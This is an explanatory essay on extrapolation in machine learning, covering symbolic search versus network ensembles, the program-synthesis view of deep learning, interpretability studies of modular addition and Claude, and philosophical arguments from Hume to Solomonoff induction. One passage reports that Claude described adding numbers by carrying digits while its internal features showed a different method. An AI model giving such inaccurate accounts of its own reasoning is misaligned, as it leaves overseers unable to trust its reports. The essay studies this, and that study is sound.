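Rocha and colleagues tested whether a learner can tell when its training data determine the answer at a distant point. The target was sin(x² + y²), whose value depends only on the distance r from the origin. They trained the learner on 1,200 points in a quarter ring with r between 1 and 2.2, then queried it at points with r between 2.2 and 4.

The sine function repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. In the training data, x² + y² runs from 1 to 4.84. A distant point where x² + y² is 8 must have the same value as one where it is 8 − 6.28 = 1.72, which lies inside the training range, so the data determine its value. A point where x² + y² is 6 has no such match. The distant points whose values the data determine form two bands, with r from about 2.70 to 3.34 and from about 3.68 to 4. They made up 56.3 percent of the distant queries.

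A symbolic search given only the raw coordinates and a fixed set of operations found the formula sin(x² + y²). Its error on the settled queries was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Rocha and colleagues compared the search with an ensemble of six neural networks. Ensembles are a common way to estimate uncertainty, because disagreement among the networks is supposed to show when they are unreliable. The ensemble's error was 4.43 on the settled queries and 4.21 on the others, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. The networks disagreed by only about a quarter of that error.

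Both of the usual warning signs were also stronger for the queries that the data had settled. These queries were on average farther from the training data than the open ones (1.16 against 0.82), and the networks disagreed more about them (0.78 against 0.57). In a random pair of one settled and one open query, the settled query was farther from the data 69 percent of the time, and the networks disagreed more about it 67 percent of the time. A detector that declined whenever a query was far from the data declined every query, including the 56.3 percent that the data had settled.

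These results are strong evidence that a query far from the data can still be answerable, but weaker evidence that a learner can work out by itself which distant queries are. Separating answerable queries from open ones requires assuming that the function repeats every 2π, which the search could discover only because sine was among its operations. The formula it found also gives correct values for the other 43.7 percent of queries, which Rocha and colleagues count as open because other functions with the same period would fit the training data and differ there. A network built from sine units, which suit this target, fitted the training data much better than a ReLU network but was still off by 1.1 to 1.3 at the new distances.

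### When the truth is missing, or the class is too broad

The accuracy guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is in the class the learner considers. Suppose the curve is the true function but the learner considers only straight lines. Exactly one line passes through the five points, so the learner has no competing hypothesis and answers 10 at x = 10 instead of declining. Li and colleagues list this as an open problem.

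Rocha and colleagues tested this by removing sine from the operations available to the search. The search returned a wrong formula without any warning, and that formula beat its closest rival by 64 units on their scoring scale, more than the 27 they require. Its error on the training data was about four orders of magnitude above the noise, so anyone who checked the fit would have noticed. Checking the fit would not reveal a problem in the example of the line and the curve, because the fit there is perfect.

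The obvious way to avoid leaving out the true hypothesis is to use a very broad class. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set that includes every computable world model. Bengio and colleagues allow every causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or code, and argue that this covers all known scientific models. A broad class is unlikely to omit the truth, but it also contains many more hypotheses that disagree.

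The learner in the first example could answer at x = 2.5 only because it kept a single curve, whose added term was very small. If it allowed any coefficient on that term, some curve through the five points would equal 1,000 at x = 2.5, and the learner would have to decline even between its data points. Some ordinary classes of hypotheses have a similar problem. Suppose an alarm sounds only when certain switches, out of 40, are all on. A learner that guesses "no alarm" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong could have to decline on the order of a million times.

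A learner can decline to answer less often if it tolerates a few mistakes or gives improbable hypotheses less weight. The Bayesian designs weight hypotheses this way, which seems to be the only workable choice for a class as broad as theirs. As a result, their guarantee depends on the prior instead of holding whichever hypothesis is true.

### When there is too little computing power or time

Checking every hypothesis is practical only for small classes. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only with very simple world models, but expect it to benefit from any advance in approximate Bayesian reasoning. An ensemble of networks approximates this reasoning by checking a handful of hypotheses instead of all of them, but those few can share a bias. In another experiment by Rocha and colleagues, where the target was 1/r², the networks in an ensemble all extrapolated to new distances in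 similar straight lines. Their disagreement was only 9 percent of their error.

Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin instead. People who want to allow an action only when the exact probability of harm is below 1 percent can require an estimate below 0.6 percent, if they know the Predictor is off by at most 0.4 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work, and it is hardest to measure on unfamiliar questions.

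Declining can also do harm. A physician who suspects bacterial meningitis cannot wait for the laboratory to identify the organism before starting treatment. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge a milder drawback, which is that a system that declines whenever a premise is missing also declines when a guess from a fitted function would have been right.

One reply is that a learner often doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true to act well. The physician can prescribe drugs that cover every plausible organism. Cohen and Hutter's agent does roughly the same when it picks the plan whose worst case is least bad. Scientist AI's guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of releasing nothing, so it can let a risky answer through when withholding it would be riskier. Neither method helps if every action is disastrous under some plausible hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's agent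 would then hand the decision to its mentor, who may not know the answer either, or may not reply in time.

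## The view that trained networks already learn programs

Chollet treats curve fitting and program search as different activities. Furman (2026) argues in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that training a neural network already amounts to a search for programs. In this view, gradient descent searches a vast space of possible computations and favors simple ones built from reusable parts. Training would then do much of what program induction tries to do, with a practical amount of computation. Furman says the idea is common among researchers at the leading AI companies, and calls the essay a snapshot of a hypothesis rather than finished research. Lucius Bushnaq sketched an earlier version in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, with what he admitted was a lot of hand waving.

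Solomonoff induction is an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and favors shorter ones, as minimum description length does. No computer can carry it out exactly, and known approximations take exponential time. Furman hypothesizes that training produces similar results by a completely different method.

### What a program inside a network would be

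Furman uses "program" to mean a computation composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. In his view, training sets up such a program inside the network, much as an engineer can configure a general-purpose chip to act as one particular circuit. This program is smaller than the whole network, which is trivially a program because a computer runs it.

Suppose a function reports whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. A table of every case needs 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. A program can check whether an odd number of the first two switches are on, then update the result for each remaining switch, which takes 19 small steps. The table and the program give the same answers, so comparing their answers would not distinguish them.

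A network with billions of parameters can implement a short program because many of its parts may do nothing. For example, deleting a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input would not change the network's output.

Furman cites as indirect evidence an experiment in which researchers trained the same kind of network on photographs with correct labels and on photographs with random ones. The network fitted both sets almost perfectly, but it labeled new photographs well only when trained on the correct labels. Furman argues that a fairly simple program produces the correct labels and no such program produces the random ones, so the network had to memorize the random labels. The result fits his hypothesis, but it would also fit other biases that suit natural images.

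### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence when they reverse-engineered a small network, a one-layer transformer, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

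It learned to treat numbers as angles and to add them by rotation, as if moving the hand of a clock:

1. The network looks up an angle for each number. In one of its five schemes, the number a sits at 14a/113 of a full turn. Whole turns make no difference, so 100 sits at 0.389 of a turn and 50 at 0.195. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. It calculates the cosine and sine of the combined angle, here 0.584 of a turn. For the cosine it uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and for the sine a similar one.
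3. For each possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the angle of c. This is 1 only if the two match, and 37 does sit at 0.584 of a turn.
4. It does the same with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14, and adds up the five cosines for each possible answer. The answer with the highest total wins.

A single scheme would score the right answer only about 0.0015 above the runner-up. When all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6. The training examples contained only pairs and their answers, so the network learned the trigonometry without being shown it.

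Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the values the network stored for each number rose and fell in regular waves. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 units mostly followed a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent.

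The network soon got every training pair right, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on those other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and it looks like the moment when the network discovered the program.

But Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm had formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on the test pairs stayed flat. Test performance jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. They attribute this to weight decay, a training penalty that keeps parameters small, because the algorithm needs smaller parameters than the memorized answers do. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks' test performance never jumped. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a theory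 of how the waves arise from random starting values.

This is strong evidence that fitting can produce an algorithm, but much weaker evidence about extrapolation. The test pairs were new combinations of the same 113 numbers the network had trained on. The network has no angle for the number 500 and cannot take it as an input. In contrast, the two rules for "ancestor" apply to anyone a user adds later.

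### Algorithms inside language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar method in three mid-sized language models trained on general text. The models represent a number as a point on a helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and the others trace circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle with period 10, for example, corresponds to the number's last digit.

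In GPT-J, one of the three, some of the middle layers copy the helices of both numbers to the position where the model gives its answer. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into a number. To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced its internal representation of the first number with the point for another number on their fitted helix. This moved the model towards the new sum by up to 86 percent as much as inserting the model's own representation of that number did. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices.

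GPT-J also correctly answered only 80.5 percent of sums of numbers up to 99, and the best of the three models answered 98.0 percent. All three did worse on larger numbers. An exact rule would not produce these errors, so the models seem to have the outline of a rule but carry it out with imprecise quantities.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model, used it to trace how internal features influenced one another, and tested their findings by suppressing or swapping features in the original. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The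 model therefore used an intermediate result, although a more direct shortcut to the answer operated alongside it.

For 36 + 59, one pathway in the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorized table to find the last digit, which is 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. The same table entry was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. One would expect a subroutine in a program to be reused like this in very different contexts.

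Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model had planned words ahead in about half of the poems they investigated. In one rhyming couplet, the model activated "rabbit" as a possible last word before writing the second line, and this influenced how the line ended. But their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. These cases show that language models contain some program-like mechanisms, but not how much of a model's behavior comes from them.

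### Sutton's argument, and reasoning at length

Furman also relies on what Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the bitter lesson. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision often began by building their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those systems. In vision, for example, researchers used to design detectors for edges and textures by hand and train only a small classifier on the detectors' output, until networks that learned everything from the pixels did better. To Furman, this suggests that training searches a space broad enough to contain good programs for very different problems.

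Cyc's history fits Sutton's argument well. But Sutton named learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation, so his argument counts against hand-written rules more than against searching for programs. He was also writing about performance on the problems researchers work on, and said little about inputs unlike the training data.

How people now use language models also supports this view. GPT-J has 28 layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. A model that writes out intermediate results can read them back and continue for thousands of steps. For instance, it could add two 500-digit numbers one column at a time.

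A fitted function still produces each of those steps. If it gets each column right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets a whole 500-digit sum right only about 61 percent of the time. It can avoid this by writing a few lines of code for a computer to run, because then it only has to get the code right once. An ordinary program then produces the answer, an arrangement close to the combination of networks and programs that Chollet himself favors.

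### "Generalized curve-fitting"

An early objection to Furman's essay was that its thesis is trivial. A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory quoted a saying from genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary search: "Learning programs is generalized curve-fitting." The commenter has students find a small program that fits a curve as an exercise. As far as the commenter could tell, the essay's main point was that programs are fancy curves.

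Furman answered that his claim was close to the reverse. Searching for a program is obviously a kind of function fitting. His much less obvious claim was that fitting a neural network, which looks like generic function fitting, behaves like a search through nearly all efficient programs with a preference for simple ones. Fitting a polynomial does not behave this way, because the result can only be a polynomial.

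The commenter then asked whether many people really didn't already hold this view. The commenter expected trained networks to resemble evolved programs, which are modular in many ways but also fragile and full of odd connections, and to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest ones.

The two mostly agreed about what networks do but disagreed about whether it was new. The claim matters for extrapolation even if Furman is right. If trained networks do learn programs, training can still settle on the wrong one when several fit the examples, as program induction can.

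### Short programs that training misses

Other commenters questioned whether training favors simple programs. Suppose there are 100 switches, and the right answer depends on whether an odd number of six particular ones are on. A program for this takes only five small steps. But the time gradient descent needs to learn the parity of k switches out of n grows roughly as nᵏ, which here is 100⁶, or a trillion. A learner that has identified five of the six switches still does no better than guessing, so partial progress barely reduces its error.

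Furman agreed that this is a real gap between training and Solomonoff induction, and added another example. Cryptographers use short programs whose output looks random, and if training could learn such a program in a reasonable time, it would break the encryption. Training therefore favors short programs only when it can reach them through a series of small improvements.

Another commenter pointed out that generalization depends on which function a network computes, not how. A complete lookup table and an algorithm that give the same answers everywhere generalize equally well. Furman replied that how a network computes its function matters during training, because two networks can compute the same function with different parameters, and a small change to those parameters may improve only one of them. The commenter also noted that the choice of architecture affects how well networks generalize,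 which a universal preference for simplicity would not explain by itself.

There is also no agreed definition of a program in a space of continuous parameters. One can gradually change a network's parameters until it runs a different program, and no point marks the switch. Furman concedes this and hopes that singular learning theory, the source of the cost formula in the first section, will provide a definition.

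### Telling which program a network has learned

The program in a network may also be a shortcut. "Go right" works in CoinRun as long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, and it is probably simpler than "find the coin". Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival study by Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of one algorithm. Claude's rough estimates and memorized table look like heuristics of this kind. Such a collection can be accurate on ordinary sums but unreliable for numbers much larger than those common in the training text.

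A network's behavior alone often doesn't reveal which program it has learned. The modular-addition network answered every training pair correctly both when it had memorized the answers and after it had learned the algorithm. Different algorithms can also give the same correct answers. Researchers found that some networks do modular addition by a method called "Pizza" instead of the "Clock" method described above. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can change which mechanism a network learns.

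Asking the model how it computes an answer doesn't settle the question either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no such procedure in its internal features. Claude had learned to produce explanations of this kind, which are common in its training text, separately from learning to add.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) notes that much of the research on the algorithms language models use to learn from examples in a prompt relies on behavior or theory instead of examining the models' internals. When researchers look inside large networks, they usually find something much messier than the circle of 113 numbers. Furman replies that the tools may be inadequate. He cites a study that applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip running Atari games. Disabling transistors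 one at a time revealed very little about the games, even though the chip was running programs. His argument is a fair warning against concluding that networks contain no programs, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure to find a program could be blamed on the tools.

### Reading the program out

If a network does hold a program, its behavior on inputs unlike the training data depends on which program it is, and reading the program might reveal that behavior before deployment. The line and the curve both fit the five data points, but anyone who sees their formulas can tell them apart. A developer who could read the program inside a CoinRun agent might likewise find the rule "go right" before anyone moved the coin.

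In the idealized version of the modular-addition network's algorithm, the score of each possible answer depends only on how far it is from the right one. A person who knows the five frequencies can therefore calculate that the right answer scores highest for all 12,769 pairs, without testing any of them. But the idealized algorithm accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, so a proof about the network itself would also have to show that the remainder never changes an answer.

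*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer that adds multi-digit numbers. The researchers fully verified this transformer, then inserted it into a larger untrained network and trained the combined network to add and subtract. The combined network reused much of the original adder, which left less to verify.

Such analysis has taken much manual work, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can do some of it. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model receives a network's parameters as text and cannot run the network, so its task is closer to reading code than to watching a program run. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the study with Claude, including a test of whether Claude rediscovers a known method of analyzing transformers without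 being told about it.

Reading out the whole program of a model in commercial use is still a long way off. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A partial reading can reveal a bad program in a model but cannot rule one out.

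## The view that no learner can avoid extrapolating

A developer who could read the whole program inside a network would know what the network will do, but not whether that is right. "Go right" looks like a bad rule for CoinRun only to someone who knows that the coin can move, because the rule fits every training level. On one long-standing view, all learning from experience has this limit. On that view, a system that uses a program, a proof or a set of rules instead of a fitted curve still depends on a guess about unseen cases, though the guess is made at a different point.

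### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher David Hume published the classic argument in 1748, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. He separates relations of ideas from matters of fact. Anyone can establish a relation of ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty, by thought alone. The claim that the sun will rise tomorrow is a matter of fact, and denying it involves no contradiction.

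Hume asks what entitles someone whose bread has always been nourishing to expect the same of the next loaf. No proof can justify this expectation, because we can conceive of nature changing its course, so that something falling from the clouds looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. Experience can't justify it either, because every argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in question.

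Hume thought that only "a fool or madman" would stop relying on experience. But he noticed that people rely on it selectively. For example, nobody expects all eggs to taste the same just because they look alike.

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman posed this selectivity as a separate problem, using the word "grue" (green if examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue). The emeralds examined so far fit both "grue" and "green", but the two words lead to different predictions about the first emerald examined after that date.

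Whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words it starts from, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to dismiss it. Goodman showed this by defining "bleen" the other way round, as blue before the date and green after it. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Goodman proposed favoring words that people have often used in successful predictions. That describes a human habit well enough, but it doesn't show that the habit will keep working.

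### Every learner is average if every world is equally likely

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a small example to illustrate a mathematical relative of Hume's argument. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including the method of always predicting the opposite of the day before.

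The general theorem, due to David Wolpert, applies when the set of inputs is finite and each answer is scored only as right or wrong. If every possible target function is equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set. With two possible answers, that error is 50 percent.

The proof mostly consists of counting functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the example of functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers. A learner has seen that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible output for 0. A learner that starts with equal confidence in every function therefore learns nothing from the data about the output for 0.

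Standard advice in learning theory is to choose a small hypothesis class, so that a good fit is less likely to be luck. In this arithmetic, which wraps around after 18, there are 361 straight lines and 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². One of those cubics passes through all three points and gives 9 at 0. The cubics look contrived, but the advice doesn't favor the lines over them, because the two classes are the same size.

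The theorem's weak point is its assumption that all targets are equally likely. This makes the answers already seen statistically independent of the answers still to come, so accepting the assumption means assuming that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the burden is on Wolpert to justify the assumption, not on his critics to justify rejecting it.

Real data also look nothing like data drawn uniformly at random. At most about one in 500,000 sequences of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Yet in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets far below their original size. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks were still biased toward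 the correct labels over random ones, which suggests that very different problems share some structure that a single bias can exploit.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and doesn't believe that real problems follow it. An algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on, and learning that those problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't show which algorithm is aligned with them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that all algorithms also perform equally well under some non-uniform distributions.

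Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning the right bias from past problems, with whole problems in place of single inputs. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution in which each creature is born with a fixed function and dies if it gives a wrong answer. If the first generation contains every function equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. The survivors generalize only if the first generation was already skewed towards the right kind of function. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the same objection to statisticians who want a formal procedure for choosing their models, since the procedure itself builds in a choice of the same sort.

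Even without the uniform assumption, any algorithm that takes only data as input will fail in some situation where another algorithm succeeds. This weaker theorem rules out a universal learner of that kind, but it does not show how often such situations arise, which a developer would want to know.

### Two causal graphs for one set of records

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, gives an argument that needs no assumption about all possible worlds. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that 50 take a daily supplement, of whom 40 are healthy, while only 10 of the other 50 are. Two causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, can account for this:

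- **Supplement → health.** Half the people take the supplement. It gives them an 80 percent chance of being healthy, against 20 percent for everyone else.
- **Health → supplement.** Half the people are healthy anyway. Healthy people have an 80 percent chance of taking the supplement, and unhealthy people 20 percent.

Both graphs imply the same four numbers. Suppose a government gives everyone the supplement. Then 80 people in 100 will be healthy if the supplement causes health, but the number will stay at 50 if health causes people to take the supplement.

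Surveying another million people wouldn't help, because the graphs predict the same results for every survey. Preferring shorter descriptions wouldn't help either, because each graph needs one arrow and the same three percentages. Predicting the policy's effect requires a causal assumption from another source, such as knowledge of what is in the pills.

With three or more variables, observations can sometimes rule out a graph, though usually several remain. For example, if a graph links two variables only because both cause a third, those two should be uncorrelated, and the data may show that they are correlated. A randomized trial would settle the direction of the arrow between the supplement and health, if the random assignment affects health only through the pills. Applying the result to everyone then assumes that other people respond as the participants did.

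This argument applies well beyond curve fitting, the label Pearl famously uses to dismiss deep learning. A program search or a rule writer with only the survey would face the same limit.

### Solomonoff's mixture

The best candidate for a universal method is Solomonoff induction, the ideal learner behind the preference for short programs. It predicts a sequence of bits one at a time. Its hypotheses are all the computable sources, that is, all the ways a program could assign probabilities to sequences. A source μ whose shortest program is K(μ) bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−K(μ), and the learner gives a sequence x the probability

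ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x),

where the sum runs over all the sources. To predict the next bit, it divides the probability of the sequence with that bit added by the probability of the sequence so far.

Suppose there were just two sources, "always 1" with a weight of 1/4 and a fair coin with a weight of 1/16. After four 1s, "always 1" still contributes 1/4, while the coin contributes 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256. The mixture then gives another 1 a probability of about 99.2 percent.

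The guarantee follows from the fact that ξ(x) is a sum that includes the true source. It can never be smaller than 2^−K times the true probability, where K is the length of the shortest program for that source. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses this to show that the mixture's total loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, exceeds the true source's by at most K bits. A standard inequality (Pinsker's) converts this into a limit on squared error. If we add up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over the whole infinite sequence, the expected total is at most

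(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.347K.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347. The limit holds for every computable source, so the errors must eventually die out, but it doesn't restrict when they occur. For example, a source might print a billion zeros and then only ones. Its program is short because a billion is a short number to write down. After the billionth zero, the mixture assigns a probability close to 1 to another zero, but the next digit is a one. This is "grue" with the date set at a billion. It requires only a late change in an ordinary source, not one of the hostile programs that some researchers fear the mixture contains.

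The guarantee also requires the learner to receive the correct answer after each prediction. If a system stops learning when training ends and the change comes during deployment, it could go on predicting zeros forever.

No one can run the method, either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why no computable learner could take its place. For any such learner, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one the learner rates less likely, or either bit if it rates them equally. A program can generate this sequence, so a universal learner should learn to predict it, but this learner never gives the correct next bit more than a 50 percent chance.

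The bound also depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which stops mattering in the very long run but can matter a great deal with a finite amount of data. A 1,000-bit translator adds 347 to the bound, and a language with a built-in instruction for "grue" would make green the more complicated hypothesis. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of prior probabilities amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language.

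Advocates of Solomonoff induction answer the charge that its language is arbitrary by measuring description length relative to what the learner already has. For someone who owns a copy, the words "text of *Hamlet*" are enough to specify the whole play. The advocates prove that a rival can then beat the Solomonoff mixture only to the extent that the rival's code already contains extra information about the data. This is a good answer, but the learner still needs a starting point. They accept this, and agree with Hume that any method that makes meaningful predictions begins with a bias from outside the data.

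### Matching the mechanism

Rocha and colleagues hold that a model generalizes outside its data only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that produced the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to the mechanism's in a way that preserves the mechanism's relations for every admissible input. Code that multiplies x by itself meets this standard for x², apart from rounding, but connected line segments fitted to x² do not, however small their error inside the training range.

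In one of their experiments, a group of networks with built-in rotational symmetry extrapolated correctly to new angles but not to new distances. The target was 1/r², where r is the distance from a center. At angles outside the training data, the average error stayed at about 0.05. At new distances it rose to 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

Rocha and colleagues claim that this pattern is general, and that so far people have had to supply the match. Physicists' networks that conserve energy exactly do so because somebody wrote the conservation law into the architecture, and the motion they predict is still approximate. A network given rotational symmetry doesn't discover the inverse-square law by itself. Making the network larger enlarges the fitted part without changing the exact part.

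They say that the criterion is not a theorem. It is also close to a definition, since a system that is exactly right everywhere must in some sense match the mechanism. Many applications don't need exactness, and an approximation may be good enough some distance beyond the data. The criterion doesn't include a way for the learner to tell that it has found a match, and Hume's question would arise again for any such test.

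The claim about people seems too strong in one sense, because they have supplied the answer less consistently than the language for expressing it. The network that learned modular addition learned its trigonometry from pairs and answers, though only for 113 fixed numbers. Rocha and colleagues describe a learner called ∂ILP that saw only the integers from 0 to 6 and found a program that works for integers of any size, but it was given a language of rules in which that program was short. DreamCoder adds to its own language, but people chose the tasks it practiced on, as Rocha and colleagues point out about such systems.

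### What would count against the view

Deduction is an exception, and Hume allowed for it. A sorting program proved correct doesn't extrapolate when it sorts a new list, and neither does a rule engine that applies the definition of "ancestor" to a new family. People define the right answer in these cases, so there is no hidden mechanism to guess. When the premises describe the physical world, deduction still adds no extrapolation, but all the risk remains in the premises. Hume points out that geometry helps people apply a law of motion to a machine, but that they discovered the law by experience and could not have found it through geometry alone.

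Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that nobody needs a justification of induction that covers every case. Many standard algorithms take a model as an input alongside the data, and provably do nearly as well as that model allows. An engineer who fits a line to measurements of a spring still has to assume that the spring obeys Hooke's law, but that assumption is specific enough to argue about and needs much less support than the claim that nature is uniform.

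The success of simple theories in science is harder to weigh. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation to infer an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. In 1859 he attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained the irregularity in 1915. The same simple law had extrapolated well in the first case and failed in the second, and Le Verrier had no way to tell in advance which would happen. The overall record of simple theories is still good evidence that a bias towards simplicity suits the world, at least for anyone who accepts that past success is evidence. Hume argued that nothing independent supports that assumption.

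The natural abstractions hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, would explain why the bias works. According to the hypothesis, very different minds will settle on roughly the same concepts because the world itself makes a few summaries useful. For example, a learner can predict how hard the gas in a tank will push on a piston from the temperature, volume and amount of gas, knowing almost nothing about individual molecules. If the hypothesis is right, "green" has an advantage over "grue" that doesn't come from human language, and a capable learner would find the right concepts without a designer supplying them.

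Agreement between systems would not be enough to confirm this. The ReLU networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on 1/r² made nearly the same predictions at new distances, and all of them were wrong. Much better evidence would be systems with different architectures, trained on separate data, that kept agreeing on unfamiliar inputs and were also correct. That would count heavily against the claim that people must supply the structure, but not against Hume, since the learners would still depend on the world continuing as before.

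No record of success could refute Hume, because he can ask of any method why it should succeed next time. For the same reason, his argument gives no grounds for preferring one AI design over another. The claim about people is easier to refute, and Rocha and colleagues list results that would refute their position. One is a fitted system that stays exactly right on inputs an adversary has chosen, when the true function isn't piecewise linear. Another is a system that carries exact structure from one domain to the next without anyone specifying it again. The last is a network that can't represent a mechanism exactly, but whose errors outside the training data keep shrinking, at a rate that doesn't slow, as networks and datasets grow.

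## Whether explicit programs generalize further in tests

Experiments can measure how far different learners generalize beyond their training data, though they can't solve Hume's problem of induction. The clearest evidence comes from small studies in which researchers control everything the learner sees. The ARC-AGI contests involve far more capable systems, but it is harder to tell why those systems succeeded.

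### Longer inputs than in training

A common test is to train a network on short inputs, such as sums of small numbers, and then give it longer ones. Code that adds column by column handles the longer inputs easily.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) collects many results of this kind. Two groups trained transformers to add or multiply numbers with many digits. They made large advances by simplifying the task and adapting the training to it, but neither achieved perfect accuracy on longer numbers. Another group trained transformers to imitate finite-state machines, which switch between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. The transformers learned shortcuts that were nearly perfect on the training distribution but unreliable elsewhere. In another study, transformers solved every new reasoning problem drawn from the training distribution but did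 no better than chance on problems drawn from a different one, although they could represent the correct rule. Delétang and colleagues reported similar results in 2023.

Addition shows how a shortcut can do so well in training. Suppose a network computes the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right. It goes wrong when the digits in each of those three columns add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right. This is rare, so the network gets about 99.7 percent of random ten-digit sums right. But it gets 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong, and it would make at least one mistake in about 36 percent of random thousand-digit sums.

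György and colleagues argue that this gap follows from the goal of training. Statistical learning, the usual approach, tries to make the average loss small over inputs from some distribution. Exact learning, which Dana Angluin defined in 1988, tries to make the *largest* loss small:

L*(θ) = max over all valid inputs x of loss(x, θ),

where θ stands for the parameters. If each sum scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, the carrying shortcut has an average loss of about 0.003 on ten-digit sums and an exact loss of 1, the worst possible. A low exact loss is the same thing as a low average loss under every distribution of inputs.

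They also prove that the gap can be huge even for very simple rules. Their example is a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each 1 in a string of zeros and ones and compares the total with a threshold. A statistical learner needs an extremely large number of examples to avoid learning a shortcut, unless someone tailors both the learner and the training distribution to the task. The result covers transformers trained by gradient methods.

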